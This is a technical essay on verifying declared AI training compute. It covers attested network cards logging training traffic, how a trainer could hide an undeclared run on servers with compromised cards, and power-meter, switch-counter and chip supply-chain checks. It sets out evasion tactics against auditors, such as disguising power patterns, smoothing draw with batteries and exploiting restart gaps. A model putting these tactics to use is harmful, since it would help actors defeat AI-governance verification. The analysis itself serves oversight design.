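To detect extra training steps, the auditor compares the number of links in the trainer's chain, one for each declared step, with the number of steps the network card reports. The card can count the actual steps because the servers exchange data at each one. This comparison requires no cryptographic proof, but a compromised card can report the declared number, and the protocol has no other check for extra steps.

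The count also helps keep these audits cheap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a compute-threshold audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, assuming the count has not been falsified, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 random full-step challenges.

### Why a valid run does not rule out another one

If the cards are compromised, an auditor can rely only on checks that compare the trainer's commitments with one another and with the declaration. These checks catch a trainer that commits to data from a large run while declaring a small one, but they miss a trainer that carries out the small run honestly as cover for a larger one on other machines. The network record was meant to detect that larger run.

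Baker and colleagues distinguish between verifying that declared uses of compute are what the trainer says they are and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. With dishonest cards, the auditor can still make progress on the first goal but loses the protocol's main evidence for the second. It is therefore realistic to assume that a trainer with enough dishonest cards can run a hidden job and still pass the audit.

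### A hidden job on a quarter of the servers

If only some of the cards are compromised, an auditor may still detect tampering by comparing the records from both ends of each link, where each card is meant to record every message. If server A's card is dishonest and server B's is honest, any message between them that A's card leaves out or changes will still appear correctly in B's record. The auditor will see the mismatch, but can't tell from it alone which card is wrong or whether a hardware error caused it.

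If both cards are compromised, they can omit the same message or report the same false hash. The trainer decides which servers work together, so it can run the hidden job only on servers with compromised cards. As long as those servers exchange training traffic only with one another, there is no mismatch anywhere in the cluster. The servers would also have to avoid fetching training data from a storage server with an uncompromised card, perhaps by loading the data onto their own drives beforehand.

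A rough calculation shows how much training this could hide. The numbers are assumptions for illustration, not a published result. Take a cluster of 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and let 500 of the servers have dishonest cards. Assume that each GPU sustains 4×10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic, and that the job runs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

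500 × 8 × (4×10^14) × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2×10^25 operations

A 90-day training job on 500 servers would cross the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations after about 72 days. Roughly 400 servers would reach the threshold in 90 days, and roughly 100 would reach it in a year. Many AI servers have a separate network card for each GPU, in which case the trainer would need to control all 4,000 cards in the 500 servers.

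### Accounting for the missing capacity

The 500 servers are a quarter of the cluster, so the trainer has to explain what they were doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it did not train a model above some threshold. The developer would verify all the work in its data centres and show that the total adds up to their full capacity. A special processor would confirm which chips were idle or offline. But a supply-chain adversary could compromise this processor too, and without it the auditor has only the trainer's word that a server was idle.

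The sums can also be misleading when everyone is honest, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5×10^25. In the cluster above, the hidden job is a third of the work the other 1,500 servers could do in the same time. An auditor who allowed 50% for repeated calculations, without checking how many there were, would miss it.

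### What power use could reveal

An auditor can bring its own power meter for the supply cable, and the meter does not depend on the card maker. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Several studies have since measured this.

The simplest approach is to compare total energy use with the declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured NVIDIA A100 GPUs to find out how much hidden work a trusted meter could fail to rule out. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, which the trainer controls and the meter cannot see. A trainer can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on something else. The limit on hidden work,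 as a share of the machine's capacity, is the smaller of two quantities:

s·u + i and (1 − u)·g

Here u is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, s reflects uncertainty about the energy cost of that work, i reflects uncertainty about idle power, and g is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs. The first quantity is an energy limit, and the second is the machine time left over. The measurements imply that s is about 2.14 and i is about 0.26, with g equal to 2.

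For a server declared idle, u is zero and the limit is 0.26. The limit falls to about 0.05 if each hidden operation uses as much energy as in the less energy-intensive of two real transformer workloads that the researchers measured. A hidden training job at normal speed would therefore stand out. The idle A100 drew 63 to 96 watts, while a busy one can draw around 400. The auditor could also require the trainer to switch idle servers off, which would remove most of the uncertainty about idle power.

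A careful trainer would instead declare that the 500 servers were doing light work, such as answering users' requests with a finished model (inference). The limit on hidden work peaks at 1.16 when declared work takes up 42% of capacity, which is more than the whole machine could do in the declared format. Real schedules may never reach this worst case, but the researchers demonstrated an attack that hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. They could lower the limit to 0.059 only under strict conditions, such as the auditor rerunning the declared work and knowing the chips' clock speeds. No method for observing those speeds is ready to deploy. The results come from one GPU model and do not give a limit for a whole data centre.

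#### Looking at the pattern instead of the total

Training and inference also draw power in different patterns. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

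*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of training. It learns what the declared work looks like on a particular GPU and flags anything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 16,000 GPUs would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate a rate with confidence. An auditor could look for alarms that persist across hundreds of servers, which a hidden job of this size would cause.

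The method also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the method no longer detected a training process that shared the GPU with inference, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. An auditor would have to supervise these recordings as carefully as the later monitoring.

Putting a probe on every GPU may be impractical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a single meter for a whole facility would be enough. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, a detector that tracked this pattern caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise varied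 the amount of work in each step, and 13% of the runs disguised this way escaped detection for a full day. In a test with a small language model, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that penalty held at scale, a hidden job of 1.2×10^25 operations would produce a model no better than an ordinary run of about 6.4×10^24.

These results do not transfer directly to the example, because the power data was simulated and the detector also responds to permitted training. If the other 1,500 servers were running declared training, a meter for the whole building would detect training with or without a hidden job. The auditor would need separate meters for the servers that were supposed to be doing something else. A trainer could also use batteries to smooth out the power draw, in which case the meter would have to sit between the batteries and the servers.

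Even an imperfect power meter reduces the risk that compromised cards will hide a job, which sampling cannot do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the trainer controls enough cards to hide a job, the meter misses 13% of hidden jobs, and the two failures are independent. The chance of both is then 0.13%. This is still about 30 times the sampling term, and the failures may not be independent, because a trainer able to compromise hundreds of cards would presumably also try to disguise its power use.

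### Evidence from other equipment and from people

GPUs have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use, which are much easier to collect than outside measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these counters to identify training with 98.2% accuracy, though accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads. The method works only if the trainer cannot tamper with the readings, so the auditor has to trust the GPU's hardware and firmware. If the same company makes the GPU and the network card, a supply-chain compromise there could affect both sources of evidence.

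Network switches, which pass messages between servers, typically count the bytes that go through each port. A server that sent one gigabyte per second for 90 days would add about 7.8 petabytes to its port's counter, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the server was idle. The auditor could also compare the counters with the totals the cards report. The counters would not show what the messages contained, so the trainer could declare some other job with similar traffic. The trainer could also connect the 500 servers through a switch that the auditor does not know about. Switches have their own firmware and supply chains, and NVIDIA sells both switches and cards, so the auditor would gain more from switches by a different maker.

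If the trainer moved the hidden model out of the data centre over the network, a record of all outside traffic, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would include the transfer. People may also notice a job that occupies 4,000 GPUs for three months. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work among their largely independent ways to verify an agreement. None of these requires a trustworthy chip, but how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many accomplices the trainer needs and how loyal they are.

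## The view that attested cards are good enough to start with

The main argument for starting with attested cards is that they could be ready sooner. Many clusters already contain SmartNICs, so a trainer could begin with new firmware instead of waiting for new hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their protocol could reach a deployable proof of concept about 36 months after June 2026. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years, because engineers would have to design, formally check, manufacture and certify the chips before installing them across whole clusters.

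Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part study of hardware-enabled guarantees, give a shorter but overlapping range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for building verification hardware into AI chips. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier work. They wanted verification ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for 2025 to 2030, because AI developers may still be using those facilities after 2030.

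Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose attested cards only for early adopters, with auditor-owned taps as the long-term goal. Their 36-month estimate covers the whole protocol with either device as the witness, so it is as much a reason to choose taps over new AI chips as to choose cards. The card's advantage over the tap is that it is already installed. Commercial taps exist, but the designers still list an open, formally verified tap that can hash at 400 gigabits per second as an unsolved problem.

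Most of the work on cards would carry over to taps. Both devices hash messages the same way, and both need repeatable training and a documented message format. Early adopters could solve those problems with cards while others standardise the taps.

The 36-month estimate could still prove optimistic, because it depends on a faster way to make training repeatable, on the mapping from tensors to network messages, and on a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. Nobody has demonstrated such a proof. The designers call it their highest-risk milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

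### What a company could do without a government's help

Attested cards look more adequate against a company under domestic regulation than against a state. Petrie and Aarne treat such a company as a covert adversary and expect it to involve only a few trusted employees in an attack, because others might report it. If inspectors check machines at random, the company can physically alter only a small number of devices, which it might then report as lost. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to an attack.

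Without the card maker's help, a company would have to compromise the cards in all 100 to 400 servers needed for the hidden job described earlier. Opening that many cards by hand would be hard to conceal.

A company might not have to open any cards. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could find or buy information about a firmware flaw, which would also let it deny intent if caught. A flaw that works on one card may work on every card of the same model. The company could also bypass the cards altogether. The number of accomplices needed is not a firm limit either, since dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's emissions cheating.

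Petrie and Aarne argue that verification does not have to be unbreakable, as long as most actors would lose more by cheating than they would gain. Attested cards could plausibly meet that standard for a rule that requires companies to report their training compute. They are less likely to meet it for a treaty, where a state has more to gain from cheating and more ways to do it.

### What NVIDIA's cards can attest today

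NVIDIA's cards use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one device request another's certificates and signed measurements. NVIDIA lists support for SPDM in its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 cards and in its NVLink6 switch chip. BlueField cards have general-purpose processor cores and can run their own software, while ConnectX cards are more specialised.

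NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* specifies what that card reports and which of the values the company also publishes for comparison:

| What the card reports | Published reference value? | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the network and security firmware | Yes | Which firmware the card loaded |
| Hashes of firmware settings chosen by NVIDIA and the server maker | Yes | Whether someone changed the settings |
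| Firmware version and security version numbers | Yes | Whether the firmware is out of date |
| Minimum security version numbers | No | How old a release the card might still accept |
| Status of debug tokens, which unlock support and debugging functions | Yes, with every flag clear | Whether someone has unlocked those functions |
| Hashes of the hardware configuration | No | Whether the configuration differs from an earlier reading |

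These measurements would expose a trainer that installed an old release or left a card in debugging mode. One debug flag covers only the time since the last reset, so the auditor would need frequent readings. The hardware hashes are less useful, because an outsider has no published value to compare them with and a hidden circuit might not change them.

None of the measurements covers traffic. To use these cards for traffic records, someone would have to write firmware that hashes messages, and NVIDIA would have to sign it and publish its reference values. On a BlueField card, the auditor would also have to query two roots of trust. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes one for the processor cores and network circuits and another for the controller that manages the board.

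#### BlueField-4

NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for the newer BlueField-4 lists a top speed of 800 gigabits per second, 64 processor cores, secure boot and SPDM attestation. However, NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* does not list BlueField-4 as a supported device, so an auditor would need to confirm that reference values are available. NVIDIA expected the first cards to arrive in 2026 as part of its Vera Rubin systems. A market-news summary, *NVIDIA Adds 1,000x Faster DOCA Security to BlueField-4 STX*, reports that Vera Rubin is in full production.

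In the Vera Rubin NVL72 server trays, NVIDIA connects BlueField-4 to separate ConnectX-9 cards and uses it to manage them. Petrie and Aarne describe the earlier GB200 version of these racks, in which ConnectX-7 cards carry the traffic between racks and a separate network handles storage and the internet. If trainers keep this arrangement, the gradients will pass through the ConnectX cards, while the spare processor cores are on BlueField-4. The ConnectX cards would then have to either do the hashing themselves or send BlueField-4 a copy of everything.

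This weakens the claim that the necessary equipment is already in place. Clusters have attestable cards on the right cables, but those cards may not be able to run a hashing program.

### A card that attests every message

Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) built TNIC, a card that comes closer to what an auditor needs. They designed it for cloud services that must keep working when some of their servers misbehave. It uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The attestation unit sits between the circuits that fetch data from the server's memory and those that send it over the network, so every message passes through it.

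For each outgoing message, the unit computes a 64-byte tag:

α = HMAC(K, message ‖ counter ‖ device ID)

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, K. The counter goes up by one with each message. The receiving card recomputes the tag, checks that the counter has the expected value, and only then delivers the message to the server. Removing a message from a traffic record with such counters would leave a gap in the count.

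The researchers used Tamarin, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for possible attacks, to check the card's start-up, attestation and messaging. They proved that any message a card accepts came from a genuine card in a valid state, and that messages cannot go missing, change order or arrive twice without detection. The proof does not show that the circuits implement the protocol correctly. The trusted part of the design is 2,114 lines of code, compared with about 2.3 million for a system whose trusted part includes an operating system, so an auditor could realistically read all of it.

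*TNIC* shows that a card can attest messages as they pass through, if its maker is honest. It does not address supply-chain attacks, because its threat model assumes that the manufacturer, the supply chain and the company that prepares the FPGA configuration are trustworthy.

In tests on real cards with 100-gigabit ports, producing one tag took about 23 microseconds, including 16 to move data to and from the card. That was at least twice as fast as using the secure areas of Intel or AMD processors. Sending a message took 3 to 20 times as long as on a similar card without attestation, and the gap widened for larger messages because a single HMAC cannot be computed in parallel. The results for complete applications are less direct because the researchers did not have enough cards, so they ran the software on ordinary servers and added delays to imitate the card.

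A traffic record could avoid some of these delays, because a card can hash many chunks of a Merkle tree at once and can forward a message before it finishes hashing. But the card would have to sign each Merkle root with a private key that never leaves it, rather than use HMAC. HMAC uses the same key to create and check a tag, so an auditor who could check the tags could also forge them.

### Repurposing or replacing the card

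Petrie and Aarne consider putting verification into the network card as part of a broader design. A small processor that outsiders can audit, which they call an interlock, would sit on the path into the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. They see the network card as a promising place for the interlock because the card already handles traffic between servers. The interlock would not depend on how the AI chip works internally, so it would be easier to adapt to new chips.

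The trainer could change the firmware on its existing card or install a different card. New firmware is quicker to deploy, but the card's maker has to sign it, and auditors might struggle to confirm what it does on a proprietary chip. Replacing the card avoids both problems if the new one has an open design, but it adds a device with its own supply chain.

Both moves have precedents. Amazon's Nitro system already uses network cards to enforce security boundaries between customers, and Amazon fits network cards from a different manufacturer into its NVL72 systems. Petrie and Aarne warn that large cloud companies have their own hardware and procedures for managing and encrypting their networks, so switching to another card would probably be possible but expensive.

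A network card can also read the AI chip's memory directly, so it could take occasional snapshots of the weights or activations. This might help with traffic that stays inside a server, which the card otherwise misses. But a sophisticated trainer might tamper with these readings on their way to the card. Also, when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's secure mode for its AI chips blocked outside devices from reading their memory directly.

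### Whether the cards can hash fast enough

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare how fast different devices compute SHA-256 hashes. A 400-gigabit port carries up to 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, and an 800-gigabit port carries twice that.

| Device | SHA-256 speed | Share of a 400-gigabit port | Share of an 800-gigabit port |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueField-3 | About 10 GB/s | 20% | 10% |
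| Marvell OCTEON 10 | 12–25 GB/s | 24–50% | 12–25% |
| BlueField-4 (expected) | About 40 GB/s | 80% | 40% |
| FPGA in a tap (design target) | 100 GB/s or more | All | All |

The shares are for traffic in one direction. They halve if the card hashes both what it sends and what it receives, which it must do if the auditor wants to compare records from both ends of a link.

BlueField-3 is slow partly because NVIDIA removed the SHA-256 circuits that BlueField-2 had, so 16 processor cores do the hashing instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count BlueField-4 among the devices that could keep up, but the speed they estimate for it is below its full port speed. The BlueField-4 datasheet lists circuits for AES encryption but none for SHA-256.

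A card with enough memory can briefly receive data faster than it hashes it without losing any. BlueField-4 has up to 128 gigabytes. If traffic arrived at 100 gigabytes per second and the card hashed 40, the backlog would fill the memory in about two seconds. The memory would be enough for short bursts, but only if average traffic stayed below 40% of the port's capacity.

#### What an incomplete record can still show

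None of the cards in the table can therefore guarantee a complete record on a busy port running at the card's top speed. But a card can count messages without hashing them, so the auditor can still count training steps, which is the least demanding way to check a compute threshold.

An incomplete record can also reveal a large hidden job if the card chooses which messages to hash at random. Suppose a quarter of the messages in the record belong to such a job, and the auditor asks the trainer to account for 50 of the recorded messages, picked at random. The chance of picking none from the hidden job is 0.75^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million, whether the card hashed all of the traffic or only a fifth of it. But a card that hashes only a fifth of the traffic has an 80% chance of missing a single altered message.

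The auditor also has to choose from the steps that the card recorded. Suppose that 1% of steps contain a false message that only the traffic record could expose, and the auditor picks 1,000 steps at random, without regard to the record. The chance of missing every false message is about 1 in 23,000 if the card hashed every relevant message, but 14% if it hashed a random fifth of them. Picking the 1,000 steps only from those the card recorded brings the chance back to about 1 in 23,000.

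All of this depends on the trainer not knowing which messages the card will hash. If the card hashed whatever it had time for, the trainer could hide messages by sending them during busy periods. The card should also keep its choice secret until the trainer has committed to its own values for that step.

Petrie and Aarne propose a similar scheme to reduce the computation needed to authenticate traffic. Two devices share a secret random seed that determines which blocks of data carry a real authentication code and which carry a fake one. The receiving device checks only some of the real codes. Petrie and Aarne recommend keeping the cryptographic circuits running all the time, since an attacker might otherwise tell from their activity which blocks matter. The same precaution would apply to a card that hashes a sample, because the trainer owns the server and can measure the card's power use.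 Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that random checking makes the security of the whole system much harder to reason about.

### Dependence on one vendor's keys

Supporters of attested cards can partly answer the objection that the auditor relies on NVIDIA alone for keys, firmware and reference values. NVIDIA's documentation allows for third-party verification software, so an auditor need not rely on the company's own program. The auditor could also keep copies of the reference values and look for unexplained changes.

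NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes slots in which customers can store their own certificate chains. An auditor could use a slot to add its own certificate to each card after inspecting it, and then reject any card that had only NVIDIA's certificate. Stealing NVIDIA's certifying key would then no longer be enough to fake a new card that the auditor would accept. But the auditor would still rely on NVIDIA's circuits and firmware to protect the keys and report accurately.

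Using cards from two makers would reduce the dependence further. If each link had a different maker's card at each end, a false record would go unnoticed only if someone had compromised both makers' cards. Amazon's use of different cards in NVIDIA systems suggests this is technically possible. However, both makers would have to support the same record format, and hashing traffic at both ends would double the work for cards that are already too slow.

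These measures may be enough for a regulator whose own government can investigate the card makers. They would reassure a government less if it suspected that both makers answer to the same rival state. That government would have more reason to insist on a chip design it could check itself.

### Keeping a record for months

Another objection to starting with cards is that there is no protocol yet for continuous records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that DOCA, NVIDIA's software kit for BlueField cards, already provides signing and attestation functions, which designers of such a protocol could build on.

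Rules for restarts and new keys would matter in everyday use. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report of 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, or eight to nine a day. BlueField-3 creates new certificates each time it boots, so whenever an interruption restarts a card, the auditor has to link the new certificates to the old record and decide whether the gap had an innocent cause. If the auditor accepted every short gap, a trainer could cause one whenever it had something to hide.

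The protocol's existing chain of hashes offers part of a solution. If the auditor signed the chain at regular intervals, a trainer that later stole a card's key could not use it to rewrite the parts already signed. Counters like those in *TNIC* could reveal messages missing between two signatures. Attesting the card again after every restart would confirm which firmware it was running when the record resumed.

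This is much less work than designing a new chip, which supports the case for starting with cards. But a finished protocol would still depend on every card keeping its private key secret throughout the run, inside a building the trainer controls.

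## The view that chips can be made trustworthy to both sides

An auditor who accepts attested cards has to trust the maker's circuits, because outsiders cannot check them. Other researchers want to change how companies design and manufacture chips, so that even rival governments could find evidence that a chip does what it should. Ilhan and colleagues proposed such a programme in April 2026. They found no single countermeasure sufficient, so they propose combining several and checking most strictly the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. Neutral bodies would verify the work, using data-sharing methods that protect trade secrets.

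In an AI cluster, the top tier might contain the device that holds the maker's certifying key, since anyone with a copy of that key could authenticate any number of fake cards. The chips that hash and sign traffic would come next. A fan controller chip could be much lower, as long as it cannot reach the card's firmware.

Testing can also be tiered. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes a quick power measurement for every device, closer examination of the few that look unusual, and full forensic analysis of fewer still. This saves work, but a device whose Trojan goes undetected in the quick test will usually not be examined further.

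### Open roots of trust

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code. Software turns the code into a list of logic gates and their connections, then into a layout that the foundry prints in layers. If a company publishes the code, both sides can search it for mistakes and hidden functions.

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust hosted by the British non-profit lowRISC. Production chips entered fabrication in early 2025, and the project gained an official security tester in June 2026, according to lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC Joins OpenTitan Coalition as an Official Security Testing Partner* (2026). lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) describes a smaller version, begun in August, that is designed to be built into chips for wearables and other connected devices.

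Caliptra is closer to what a SmartNIC needs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 as an open root-of-trust block that designers can build into data-centre chips, where it measures the firmware and holds the chip's identity. NVIDIA therefore already has experience with an open root of trust, but it could use one without opening the rest of a card.

An inspector needs a chip's layout, not just its published code, to check that the foundry printed the same circuits. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a study of trustworthy chip supply chains, says designers rarely publish the layout because they produce it with the foundry's design kit, and the foundry's confidentiality terms cover both the kit and the layout. OpenTitan keeps its layout closed for this reason, which lets it use better manufacturing processes.

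The most advanced open kit that Flashbots found was for a 130-nanometre process. Making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much and make its power use or speed 5 to 10 times worse. A design that outsiders can check down to the layout therefore performs much worse than one made at 28 nanometres.

### Firmware that outsiders can rebuild

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same bits as the maker. An auditor can then hash its own copy and compare the result with the card's measurement, instead of accepting the maker's reference value.

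A public log addresses a different risk, that the maker signs a special version of the firmware for one customer. The maker adds the hash of every release to a Merkle tree that can only grow, and auditors reject any card whose firmware is not in it. Web browsers already use this method for website certificates. Cankaya reports in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that the system has logged over 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. Even in a single tree of that size, 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte, would be enough to show that an entry is present.

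The two sides would have to compare the log's roots regularly, or its operator could show each of them a different list. They would also need to compile the code with independently written compilers, because a compromised compiler gives everyone who uses it the same altered firmware. Neither precaution exposes a flaw that every reviewer missed, or a chip that reports the approved measurement no matter what it runs.

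The traffic-hashing program would be easy to publish because developers still have to write it. The card's existing low-level firmware would be harder to publish, since it belongs to the manufacturer and may contain code licensed from other companies.

### Keys generated inside the chip

Flashbots rejects any design in which someone loads a key from outside and considers two alternatives. A random number generator on the chip can produce a key from electrical noise and store it in memory that nothing else can write to. A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences, so the chip can reproduce the key without storing it in the ordinary way. Flashbots prefers a combination of the two.

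The advantage of the generator is that it can create the key in front of an inspector, so people who handled the chip earlier had no key to copy. Flashbots also suggests generating the key only after the operator receives the chip, but here the operator is the trainer, whom the auditor does not trust. It would be better for inspectors from both sides to watch the card generate its key and then each sign a certificate for it. A forger would then need both sides' certifying keys to register a fake card.

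A Trojan in the generator could still defeat this. If it limited the generator to 2^32 possible keys (about 4.3 billion), a computer trying 100,000 a second would get through them all in about 12 hours. The keys could still look random to anyone who sampled them, so the inspectors need evidence about the circuit as well as its output.

### Records of custody

Factories commonly burn an identifier into each chip, recording its lot, wafer and position on the wafer. Cankaya points out that an inspector can read this identifier through test pins on the board without opening the package. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC probably keeps a list of these identifiers, and Cankaya wants it to publish a Merkle root for each new batch. The root would reveal no identifiers, but if someone later deleted a chip from the list, the list would no longer match the root. Each company that handles a chip could also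 sign a record of the transfer.

These records help an auditor find missing or unexpected cards. They would improve on current export controls, under which the US government relies on companies to keep track of their products. Schneier argues in *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance* that this isn't working, since American chips have turned up in Russian weapons.

Proposals that avoid jointly trusted chips also need such records. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of MIRI's proposal, objected that the two sides must at least trust the same system for tracking chips, because otherwise a government could build a data centre without the auditor knowing. The author agreed and called the problem more political than technical.

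Custody records are much weaker evidence about what a chip does. *Silicon Provenance*, an article from the industry association SEMI, presents cryptographic identities as a way to prevent Trojan insertion. These identities can expose a substituted chip, but a foundry that adds a Trojan can give the altered chip a genuine identifier and sign every record correctly.

### Splitting manufacture between factories

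One foundry can make the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring while another adds the upper layers. Staff at the first foundry then don't see many of the connections, so they would find it harder to locate the circuits that measure firmware or hash traffic. They might still guess some connections from the layout, because design software tends to place connected gates close together. The second foundry must also be able to align its wiring with the first one's wafers.

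*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists a related method, logic encryption, which adds gates so that the circuit works properly only after someone loads a secret key. Both methods protect a designer from a foundry. They offer little protection to an auditor who distrusts the designer, because the designer can put a Trojan in the original circuit or tell the foundry what it needs to know.

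### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Governments have traditionally protected sensitive chips by using a factory they control. *Verifiable ASICs* (Walfish, 2016) notes that only five countries had cutting-edge factories on their own soil, so the others would have to accept much slower chips. Walfish, Riad Wahby and three colleagues proposed having an untrusted, advanced ASIC (a chip built for one task) do the work and prove to a slower, trusted chip that the answer is right.

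A simple example shows how checking can take less work than computing. Suppose the fast chip multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, and returns C. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. The slow chip picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Checking C this way takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or 3 million multiplications of numbers. If the chips do arithmetic modulo a prime p and the column r is uniformly random, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. The researchers' system, Zebra, uses a more general proof that covers computations with many steps.

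The scheme is worthwhile only if the two chips together use fewer resources than the trusted chip would use to run the computation alone. Zebra met that standard for some computations. However, the trusted chip also needs values prepared beforehand, and Wahby, Ji and colleagues acknowledged in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017) that the resource calculations for verifiable ASICs had ignored this preparation. *Game of Coding* (2026) still lists the computation needed to produce proofs as a major limitation of the wider field, along with a poor fit to approximate arithmetic. The poor fit affects AI training more than hashing, which is exact.

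Another reason hashing is a poor candidate is that a checker must at least read the message to know whether its hash is right, and a slow chip cannot read 50 gigabytes per second. Proofs about SHA-256 also take a lot of computation, typically requiring more than 20,000 equations for each 64-byte block.

A slow, trusted chip could instead hash a random sample of messages itself and compare the results with the fast chip's. If it checked 2% of the messages and the fast chip falsified 500, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. If only one message were false, the trusted chip would miss it 98% of the time. The trusted chip would need its own copy of the traffic, and the fast chip must not be able to predict the sample. This takes much less computation than a proof and would suit an auditor looking for a large hidden job.

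### Which parts of a SmartNIC would have to change

Applied to a SmartNIC, the programme would require evidence about every part that can affect the traffic record:

| Part | How it could affect the record | Evidence both sides would need |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Misreport the firmware or leak the device key | Open design, and a check that the factory followed it |
| Circuits that carry packets to the hashing unit | Supply different data | Open design or joint certification, with the same factory check |
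| Hashing unit and its memory | Produce or store a false hash | Open design, with the same factory check |
| Firmware | Publish a false root | Reproducible build and a public log |
| Circuit board | Contain a hidden component or connection | Inspection against an agreed layout |
| Cores for storage and other services | Interfere with any of the above | Proof that they are isolated from the other parts |

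An open root of trust covers only the first row. Even if a foundry built Caliptra into a card correctly, a Trojan in the card's secret packet-processing circuits could feed false data to approved firmware.

The last row would be difficult on existing cards, where many functions share memory and connections inside one chip. *TNIC* suggests that the trusted part could be small, but its designers built the card around that part from the start. To get the same separation on a BlueField card, NVIDIA would probably have to redesign the chip.

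#### A separate hashing chip

A small chip that only hashes and signs would be easier to assure. Its hashing circuits would need roughly 40 million transistors. SHA-256 processes a 64-byte block in 64 rounds, so a simple circuit that does one round per clock cycle hashes one byte per cycle. On an older manufacturing process at 200 million cycles per second, each circuit would hash 0.2 gigabytes per second. A 400-gigabit port carries 100 gigabytes per second across both directions, so keeping up with it would take 500 circuits. The estimate assumes 20,000 gates per circuit and four transistors per gate.

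*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors, hundreds of times more than a hashing chip would have. The hashing circuits would also be copies of one another, so reviewers would have only one small design to understand, and inspectors could compare the copies. The same report says that engineers can reliably image single-layer chips made on much older processes, but it doesn't settle how complex a chip can be and still be inspected. A hashing chip would have several layers, so it would fall between the cases the report considers.

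The main difficulty is getting data into the chip. A chip made on an older process cannot easily receive 400 gigabits per second over a few wires, and MIRI points out that the transceiver, which turns light into bits, needs a sophisticated processor of its own. Both sides might distrust that processor. The designers could reduce the problem by placing the hashing chip between the network card and the transceiver and leaving no other route on the board, so that every message would pass through the chip before reaching the cable. Any encryption would have to happen after the hashing chip, or the trainer would have to let the auditor's program link the encrypted messages to the original data.

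This arrangement loses the main advantage of attested cards, which is that trainers already own them. But trainers could still keep their AI chips and most of the network card's functions, so it would require a much smaller change than making a whole SmartNIC acceptable to both sides.

### Time and trade secrets

OpenTitan's history supports the concern about long lead times. Google announced the project in November 2019, and production chips took more than five years to reach fabrication, even though OpenTitan is a root of trust without any high-speed networking. The programme for AI governance is at an earlier stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's Hardware AI Governance Lab, which Harack co-founded, expected to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support prototypes later.

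Some measures could start much sooner. Publishing Merkle roots of chip identifiers costs almost nothing, and firmware logs need no new hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* also notes that work on the verification hardware for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles began years before the two sides signed it. This is a reason to begin designing chips before an agreement exists, but an early start does not help a government that needs verification within a year or two.

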